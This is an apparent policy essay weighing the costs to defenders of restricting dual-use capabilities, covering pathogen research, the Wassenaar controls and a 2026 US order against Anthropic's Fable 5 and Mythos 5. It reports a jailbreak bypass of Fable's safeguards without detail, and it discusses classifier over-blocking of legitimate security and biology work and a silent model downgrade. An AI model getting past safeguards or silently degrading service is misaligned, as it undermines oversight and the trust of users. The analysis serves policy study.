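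Past laboratory accidents are also a reason to doubt such a tiny figure. Three laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS occurred in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. Lipsitch and Galvani add that the H1N1 flu strain that reappeared in 1977 and circulated until 2009 probably came from a laboratory accident. Fouchier's precautions may well make his laboratory much safer than those were, but accidents are too rare to confirm a number as small as his. If there is even one chance in a thousand that his reasoning is wrong and that the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, the overall risk is still about 3,000 times his estimate.

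The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific made the most detailed assessment in 2016, under contract to NIH. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives Gryphon's estimate as a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in US research of this type would start a global pandemic. If four American laboratories did such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would imply a higher national chance of 0.04 to 0.5 percent a year, which overlaps only the upper end of Gryphon's range. Both estimates are far above Fouchier's.

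Ritterson and Casagrande, who both worked on the assessment, later called for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen (*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, 2017). Such research would help settle the dispute without requiring anyone to enhance a virus.

### Misuse of published results

Unlike an accident, deliberate misuse usually requires someone who intends harm and can steal the virus or recreate it from published work. Gryphon judged the risk of misuse to be about as serious as the risk of an accident, so including it would roughly double the total risk.

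Accidents and misuse require different measures. Better containment reduces accidents but does not prevent misuse of published methods. Misuse becomes harder if the methods are withheld, although a worker could still catch the virus. A virologist who cites an excellent safety record therefore answers only part of the case for restriction.

A laboratory that never makes a virus cannot accidentally release it, so a ban can prevent accidents even if attackers will get the capability anyway. A similar objection is that other laboratories will do the experiment instead. This has some force, since the US ban covers only federally funded work and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that three quarters of the relevant research happens in other countries. On that assumption, a US ban could remove at most a quarter of the world's accident risk, and less if researchers moved to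 places with weaker rules.

If Kawaoka was right that attackers could already work from public information, his paper added little to the risk of misuse. But his defense also requires that the paper gave health agencies useful information, so they must have needed details that an attacker could do without. That is possible, since an attacker needs only one dangerous variant, while a health agency wants to recognize many.

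The 2012 papers cannot be withdrawn, so the present ban can only stop new results from spreading. More people may become able to use the old results, especially if AI developers do not limit how much their models help with biology. Officials have become more cautious about publication. The 2013 conditions required researchers to share their results broadly, while the 2017 guidance was to communicate them "responsibly".

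### Why protection comes slowly

Mozilla can send a fix to Firefox users within days of writing it. A warning from virology leads to action only if someone samples the right animal, sequences the virus, shares the result in time and interprets it correctly, and a government then acts. If each of these five steps succeeded half the time, only about 3 percent of potential warnings would lead to action.

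A vaccine takes even longer, because developers have to test it for safety and effectiveness, manufacturers have to produce it in huge quantities, and people have to be willing and able to take it. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but more than a million people had died by then, and many countries waited much longer for enough doses.

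A pathogen can keep spreading while defenses are being developed. According to Lipsitch and Inglesby, nobody has ever stopped an easily transmissible flu strain from spreading globally once it was widespread. A software company can send the same patch to every machine, but a virus keeps changing and can escape the immunity from a vaccine. It would matter less that little of the research leads to defenses if the research were harmless, but the risk begins when the laboratory makes the virus, and any protection may come years later.

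Supporters of the research point out that slow conversion is also a reason to start early. If a vaccine takes a year to develop, starting once a pandemic has begun is too late. This is a good argument for preparing vaccines, factories and drugs in advance, but it supports making a dangerous virus only if those preparations require one.

### Where the argument is strongest and weakest

Defenders have their best case when a specific countermeasure depends on the experiment and no safer method would work. Developing high-growth vaccine strains meets this condition, and some tests of drug resistance probably do too. The case can also be strong when a virus is already spreading among people, because a laboratory escape of the same virus would add little danger, while knowing how it responds to drugs could save many lives. An experiment that gave the virus a new ability would still need its own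 justification.

The argument is weakest for making an animal virus transmissible in order to add mutations to a watch list. Safer work could provide much of the benefit, the list does not reliably predict danger, and governments have often been slow to respond to much clearer signs. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk, a laboratory would have to prevent about 1,700 deaths a year that safer research would not, just to offset the deaths it would be expected to cause. On Fouchier's estimate, almost any benefit would be enough, but Gryphon's figures make that estimate hard to rely on.

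The defensive argument is even weaker for organisms that nature would not produce, because a defense against them would be useful only if someone created them. One example is *mirror organisms*, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. The 2026 policy bans funding for creating them.

Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). His argument is reasonable for research with a clear defensive use and a moderate risk. It is less convincing for potential pandemic viruses, because even a much safer laboratory would expose people to some risk when they might gain nothing from the research.

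The list of seven outcomes does not separate these cases well, since it can cover both a resistance test for a new drug and an attempt to make bird flu transmissible. The review board could distinguish them by asking applicants which countermeasure the experiment would improve, who would use the result and why each safer method would fail. A vaccine manufacturer could probably answer all three questions. Supporters of the ferret experiments had a good answer only to the last, and only if the goal was to learn whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals.

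## What restrictions have cost defenders

Opponents of a restriction usually argue before it takes effect, so they have to predict how it will harm defenders. Three cases provide some record of what happened afterwards: an international control on hacking software, the US rules on dangerous pathogens, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models. The source of the harm in each case matters, because the government could have avoided harm caused by broad wording or a lack of warning and still restricted the capability. Harm that came from the aim itself would occur under any rule with the same purpose.

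### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on arms and on civilian technology with military uses. In December 2013, its members added controls related to *intrusion software*, largely because companies had been selling spying programs to repressive governments. The definition covered software that was designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and that also either extracted or changed data or made a program carry out instructions from outside.

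Many exploits fit this description, including those that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The drafters tried to spare researchers by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, they instead controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it. But they also controlled the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, which is much of what a researcher gives a vendor when reporting a serious flaw. Katie Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the language, writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defense.

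The Commerce Department proposed its own version on May 20, 2015. Companies would have needed a license to send the controlled products or knowledge anywhere except Canada, and the department would normally have refused one for products that included zero-day exploits. Explaining an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same American office would have counted as an export. Published information was exempt, so a researcher could have posted an exploit publicly without a license but might have needed one to report it privately to a foreign vendor. This would have made full disclosure legally easier than coordinated disclosure, which helps attackers less.

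The department received 264 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licenses. The department agreed to rewrite the proposal and never adopted it, so the heaviest burdens on Americans remained predictions. Companies and researchers mostly lost time to legal advice and negotiation.

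Some other members, including Japan and the European Union's countries, did put the 2013 controls into force. In the best-known case of an activity stopping, HP withdrew as sponsor of a 2015 contest in Tokyo because it found the licensing rules too complicated. The contest gave researchers prizes for breaking into phones, and the vendors learned of the flaws. It returned with a new sponsor in 2016, before the members had fixed the controls, which suggests that caution about unclear rules had contributed to the withdrawal as much as the rules themselves. No one seems to have measured how many vulnerability reports researchers delayed or abandoned.

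In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted knowledge shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response from export controls, and they narrowed the control on software. The United States adopted the revised controls in rules that took effect in 2022, with a license exception that lets companies send most of these items to most countries. Restrictions remain on some dealings with foreign governments, and Microsoft objected that it can be hard to tell whether a security researcher abroad works for a government.

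The exemptions kept the rule's original aim, since a company selling spyware to a repressive government still needs a license. Most of the harm to defenders therefore came from how the rule was drafted. The exemptions put the weak claim into law by protecting the activities defenders need without deregulating the whole trade.

### The US rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1996 Congress told the government to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as *select agents*, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. Congress tightened the system after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* explains that the USA PATRIOT Act limited who could have access to the listed agents. A 2002 law led to rules on possessing and using them.

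Many scientists expected this to hurt defensive research. According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that the policies might hinder work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. In a 2010 study, Dias and colleagues tested such fears by comparing the scientific literature on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, both select agents, before and after the new laws. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium not on the list.

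After 2002, scientists published more papers a year on anthrax and Ebola, and both the number of authors and the inflow of new ones increased. More organizations worked together, and the research did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the agents. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is surprising because that work posed the least danger.

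Dias and colleagues found two harmful effects. Authors entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The larger effect was that scientists published considerably fewer papers per million dollars of research funding.

It is hard to say how much of this extra cost came from the rules, because the government also greatly increased spending on biodefense after the anthrax letters. If a field's budget quadruples and it publishes twice as many papers, each paper costs twice as much. Background checks, inventories and guards could explain that, but so could spending on new laboratories or late-stage vaccine development, which yield few papers. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge in funding, so it is a better control for the turnover of authors than for the cost of papers.

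The law caused only some of the burden that came from security. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that government agencies added stricter programs of their own. Anyone handling Ebola would also need expensive containment even if there were no regulation.

A count of papers is also a poor measure of protection. Under the decision rule, the defender loss depends on vaccines, drugs and tests that arrived late or were never developed. The study shows that the rules did not shut down the field, but it can't show how many countermeasures the same money would have produced without the rules.

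The benefit is even harder to measure. *Pathogen Security* cites 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010. None involved a theft, and only one was a confirmed loss of a select agent. This may be because the rules deterred thieves or because hardly anyone would have tried to steal an agent anyway.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic.

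Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on June 11 during a call with the White House about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

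Early in the afternoon of June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees, use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

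The open letter led by Alex Stamos had more than 40 signatures two days later. The signatories asked the government to reverse the order, make rules through a public process, and give companies time to fix problems, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department for its evidence. In their letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

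On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) published parts of the letter granting permission. Lutnick lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security weaknesses itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

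### Why the government acted

The order did not explain the danger in detail, so the government's case has to come from comments officials made about it. These officials believed Mythos had reached a new level of hacking ability. Because Fable contained the same model, someone who got past its safeguards might be able to use abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach that level and that the government wanted to harden its own defenses before anyone released a model that did.

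David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the government then issued the order "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports Sacks's complaint that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

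Officials may also have worried about who was already using Mythos. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied this. According to a source quoted by Semafor, the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass.

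If that suspicion was correct, it is the best reason for acting quickly. Anthropic can switch off a closed model at any time, but that does not undo any training a rival has already done on its answers. But the suspicion rests on anonymous sources and concerned Mythos more than Fable. It would have been a better reason to check the partner list urgently than to cut off every user of both models.

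### What weaker models could already do

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5.

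Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work, and the government has published no test that contradicts her. Officials could still argue that the bypass might have led to more dangerous abilities if someone had pushed it further, though no public evidence shows that anyone did.

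The finding weakens both the case for the order and the claim that defenders lost much, since both attackers and defenders could have switched to another model the same day. The open letter's signatories themselves wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

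They could still argue that defenders lost a better tool for some tasks. The tests covered only the handful of flaws in Amazon's report, and a stronger model may find many others that weaker models miss, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox. But users had little access to that extra ability because Fable's safeguards blocked so many security requests that professionals joked about them on launch day. A weaker model answered the blocked requests instead, so losing Fable changed almost nothing for those requests.

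Glasswing's partners, who had Mythos 5 without most of these safeguards, probably lost more. But they had used it for only three days, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept its predecessor, Mythos Preview, throughout. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, fared worse, because the order led Anthropic to withdraw its invitation to join Glasswing.

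Fable was offline for about 18 days. With the invented numbers from the first example, defenders who lose all access for 18 days lose 0.6 units of protection. The order would then have been worthwhile if it had kept an equal capability from attackers for a little over two days. A very small benefit can justify a short restriction, but the order didn't provide even that if other models could do everything the bypass allowed.

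Nobody has published a count of the patches the suspension delayed, although its exact dates make it a possible natural experiment. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustrated customers, which is evidence of disruption but not of worse security. Some disruption outlasted the order, because Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also raises more false alarms in routine programming.

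### Whether defenders need the strongest model

Several security experts argue that most organizations can protect themselves without the most capable models. Phil Venables, Google Cloud's former security chief, told Axios that companies without Mythos could run an ordinary model on their own code and still find an alarming number of flaws (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*). A company that already has more flaws than it can repair gains little protection from a better way of finding them.

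Smaller firms may not need to search for unknown flaws. According to Verizon figures cited by Axios, at least one in five security incidents in 2025 targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability. Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC recommends that such companies control who can reach their data, manage passwords and accounts properly, and keep up with known vulnerabilities.

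The security company Aisle offers evidence that specialist tools can compete with the strongest models even on difficult code. It found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. Aisle combines several models, some of which it trained on its own security expertise. But it sells this service, and 18 flaws in one program are a small sample. Mythos Preview's much better results in Firefox are evidence against the claim.

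Defenders therefore vary widely in how much they need the capability. A typical company probably needs it little, because it mainly runs other people's software. The developers of browsers, operating systems and encryption libraries need it more, because they have already removed the flaws that are easy to find and their repairs protect millions of people. Exempting a few hundred such teams from a restriction could preserve much of the defensive benefit. Exempting thousands of ordinary companies might preserve little of it if a major open-source project were left out.

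That also limits what the experts' advice implies about the June order. Most of the people who lost Fable didn't need it for security work. But the developers who might have gained most from Mythos 5 were few, so their loss would hardly appear in a survey of all customers.

### What caused the costs

| | Costs of the aim | Costs of broad drafting | Costs of suddenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | Licenses for sellers of spying tools | Most of the cost: legal risk for ordinary security research | Small in the US, where comments stopped the first version |
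| Dangerous pathogens | Vetting, inventories and physical security | Possibly some lost collaboration on safer anthrax research | Not clear |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lost access for people the government meant to exclude | Lost access for allies and foreign employees | Lost access for all other users, and damaged trust |

The June order was unusually broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by specific countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Limiting the order to citizens of those countries would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic already blocked access from inside China and could not tell which users elsewhere were Chinese citizens. An exemption for approved partners would have helped more. The government granted one on June 26, which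 suggests it could have included the exemption from the start and spared American partners two weeks without Mythos 5.

With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have been able to check nationality or build the new filter before anyone lost access. The government could answer that a public warning about a working bypass would have invited attackers to look for it. That is a reason to give notice privately, but 90 minutes was too short for any repair.

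Some of the harm may come from customers expecting another government order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that volatility in US policy weakens the trust and cooperation that countries would need in a shared crisis. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, expects European and Asian customers to turn to less erratic suppliers, and above all to Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off. If he is right, the order may have made the next restriction less effective by increasing demand for substitutes. Neither he nor Chatham House gives figures for customers who have left.

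The pathogen rules are the only restrictions whose harm to defenders has been measured systematically, and the measurement covers research papers rather than protection. The evidence on the Wassenaar controls is mostly objections, license estimates and a few public withdrawals. For the June order, the dates and Anthropic's tests are public, but the claim that defenders fell behind attackers has not been demonstrated. The harms that are easiest to trace came from the restrictions' wording and timing, so they support exemptions and advance notice far more than they support leaving the capability unrestricted.

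## Giving the capability to defenders only

Exemptions can prevent much of the harm a restriction would do to defenders, but only if someone can give defenders access without also giving it to attackers. Where that is possible, defenders' need for a capability is a reason to exempt them, but it doesn't justify leaving the capability unrestricted.

Selective access can be worthwhile even if the capability sometimes leaks to attackers. In the first invented example, delaying attackers by six months prevented 50 units of harm. The broad restriction reduced defenders' protection by 10.8 units, while selective access reduced it by only 2.4. Suppose the probability is q that attackers get the capability through the access program and keep it for the whole six months. The harm prevented then falls to 50 × (1 − q) on average. Selective access is better than no restriction if q is below 95 percent,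 and better than a broad restriction that never leaks if q is below about 17 percent.

Developers have tried to separate the two sides by identity, by task, by time and by content, and they often combine these methods.

### Vetting the users

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which Zemlin runs. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Samsung and NATO were reportedly among them (9to5Mac, *Project Glasswing is growing ahead of Mythos-class model releases*, 2026).

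Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This keeps the list short but still covers widely used software, since a patch from Apple also protects customers who never use the model.

A short list matters because any member could leak the capability. If each member has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 5 percent with 50 members and 18 percent with 200, just above the 17 percent limit in the example. With 5,000 members, a leak is almost certain. But a leak from Glasswing would probably do less harm than the example assumes, because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Anthropic can cut off a member who misuses it, whereas Fortra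 could not recall pirated copies of Cobalt Strike.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber admits far more people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for exploit code for a published flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group under stricter checks, would also do that.

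OpenAI expected GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered to vetted users, to refuse less often than GPT-5.5 but not to be much better at hacking. In September, however, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its new Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Companies can verify who people are more easily than what they intend. A reputable company may have a dishonest employee, and a criminal may steal an honest member's account. OpenAI requires members with the most permissive access to use phishing-resistant logins to make theft harder. It also says that wider access will depend on knowing which systems a user is targeting and whether the owner has agreed. The two companies do not say in their announcements how many applicants they rejected or how many members they caught misusing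 a model, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the vetting works.

### Blocking some tasks

A developer can also open a model to everyone but block certain requests. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that its *classifiers* are meant to distinguish. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

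| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, finding flaws that other models miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
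| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analyzing malware | Allow |

Fixing a known flaw makes the software's owner safer and gives an attacker little new. A working exploit saves an attacker much of the work of breaking in, so Anthropic blocks Fable from generating exploits automatically. Defenders also write exploits when a client hires them to test a network. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and a request seldom proves either. It therefore plans to block such work until it can limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

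Finding flaws is harder to classify. Anthropic lets Fable look for flaws that other widely available models can find, but tries to block searches for those that only Fable could find. This is a sensible way to limit marginal risk, but it leaves defenders with the searches for which they need Fable least. Developers of browsers and encryption libraries, who most need the blocked searches, have to get access to them through Glasswing.

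The boundary also moves as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. A model that could find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have greatly helped attackers. The same ability adds nothing today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Since classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic adds a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway. Fable's margin is wider than those of earlier models. As an invented example, suppose a million security requests include 1,000 from attackers, and widening the margin raises the share of harmful requests blocked from 90 to 99 percent and the share of legitimate requests blocked from 1 to 10 percent. The classifier would then block 90 more harmful requests and about 90,000 more legitimate ones.

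| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 | 99,900 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 8% | 1% |

The wide margin stops 90 more harmful requests but blocks almost 90,000 more legitimate ones, or 999 for each additional harmful request stopped. If every false alarm wastes five minutes, stopping one more harmful request wastes about 83 hours of work. That is worthwhile if the request would have led to a break-in at a hospital, but not if the attacker could easily have used another tool. The wide margin is also more useful against people who keep trying. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 65 percent chance of getting past the narrow margin at least once and a 10 percent chance of getting past the wide one.

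The filters raise so many false alarms because attackers are rare, and they should be even rarer among vetted users. If only 10 of a million requests from vetted users are harmful, a filter with the narrow margin misses one of them. The wide margin would stop roughly one more harmful request but block another 90,000 legitimate ones. This is a good reason to give vetted users looser filters, as OpenAI does.

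False alarms can be especially harmful in an emergency. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models in 2026, safeguards blocked leading US models from helping. Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Anthropic was much stricter in biology. It launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these diversions by about 85 percent. The update mostly helped students, patients and doctors. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecule design, so it remained unusable for professional biology and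 drug development.

Anthropic had two reasons for this caution. First, its tests suggested that Fable could give someone building a biological weapon substantial help that they could not find elsewhere, and the resulting harm could be catastrophic. Even a thousand false alarms are better than missing one request that could contribute to a pandemic. Second, harmful and beneficial work can look the same. Scientists have to grow the pathogen to make a live vaccine, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

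A better classifier cannot solve this second problem if the requests really are identical. Researchers then need a way to prove who they are. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program that loosens biology safeguards for professionals.

### Giving defenders a head start

An open-weight developer cannot vet users or block requests once people have copies of the model, but it can give defenders access first. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. According to Axios, Z.ai also said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

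Two weeks is short compared with the time repairs take. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox took a median of 19 days just to get from its public code to a release, and finders often give vendors 90 days to write a patch. In the earlier example in which repairs took a year, a five-month head start reduced the total harm from 120 units to 70. A two-week head start would reduce it only to about 115.

Z.ai's partners may have gained more than this suggests if they already knew about many of the flaws from earlier scans. But after publication, anyone could remove the safeguards that Z.ai had spent the two weeks improving. By comparison, Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale, and the classifiers still applied to Fable's buyers.

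Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned that month that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If they were right, even a much longer delay than Z.ai's would not have been enough for organizations that had not started preparing.

### Withholding the details

Someone who discovers a weakness can also tell defenders what to do without telling the public how the attack works. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They urged everyone to move quickly to *post-quantum cryptography*, a set of newer methods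 designed to withstand quantum computers. They said these methods do not share the weaknesses they had found.

This case suits selective access well because a replacement already exists. A website operator can install it without knowing how to break the old system, so most defenders have almost no need for the withheld methods, while attackers need them or must find their own. Secrecy also helps protect messages that someone has already copied, which switching to better encryption cannot do. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, as quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

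However, the advice itself reveals part of the secret. On December 2, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US systems to switch. The same day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded by "reading between the lines" that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet relies on, were likely broken or much weaker than experts had thought (Valsorda 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). A foreign intelligence service could make the same inference and would then know where to look for the attack, though it would still have to find it.

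Vaguer advice would reveal less but also help defenders less. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Together these methods protect most web traffic, and an operator who cannot replace both at once would want to know which is in more danger. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns that people without solid information may panic and rush the switch to new methods, which could take important systems offline. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the announcements had already confused security experts and were followed by a steep fall in cryptocurrency prices.

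Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them. That could give operators clearer priorities without publishing the attack, though each additional person who knows the details might leak them.

It is also unclear who counts as the affected party when almost everyone uses the cryptography. The companies went first to the US government, whose NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules that would give it a "first look" at future findings. Those rules could let the agency exploit a weakness before the people at risk knew about it.

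Anthropic does publish some results of this kind. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing them therefore did not help attackers break anything in use, and it could help designers avoid a weak method before anyone depended on it.

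### Defenders outside the programs

Small organizations are the most likely to miss out on selective access. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the AI security vendor Aisle, argued in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that large companies can make up for a missing tool with staff and money, but small firms and public bodies cannot. Baloo granted that limiting access slows the spread of hacking skills and makes attacks more expensive.

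Small organizations left out of the program lose little if it includes the vendors of their software. They lose more if no member maintains that software, or if members' patches reveal flaws to attackers before the organizations can install the patches.

Volunteer maintainers are a more serious omission, because their code is used in so many other products. Zemlin argued that they need free access, since the best security tools had previously gone to organizations with large budgets. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing's partners and other participants. But maintainers also need time to check reports and write patches, as the slow pace of open-source fixes showed.

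Foreign defenders depend on decisions made in the United States. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) observed that the first partners were mostly large American firms, although much of the world's important digital infrastructure is elsewhere. The June expansion helped, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was reportedly still negotiating its terms when the expansion began, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. ENISA then lost its invitation after the US government's order that month.

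Some defenders can benefit from a model without using it themselves. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source code gives maintainers a list of flaws rather than a hacking tool. A government could similarly use a restricted model to test a hospital's network and share only the results with the hospital. Such services reduce the number of people who need vetting, but defenders still have to fix the flaws that are found.

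### Who decides who is a defender

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that selective access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies, which decide who may use the best models and for what. A government could use the same controls to punish companies it dislikes, and Washington could cut off other countries' access whenever it chose.

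The launch of Fable 5 offers some support for this worry. At first, Anthropic silently redirected requests to a weaker model if they looked like distillation, which can help rivals copy a model. AI researchers complained that the safeguard would also hinder open-source research, and Anthropic apologized and made the redirections visible on June 11. A company that controls access for security reasons can also protect its commercial position, and users may not be able to tell when it does. Glasswing's early members included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which gained a tool that many of their competitors did not have.

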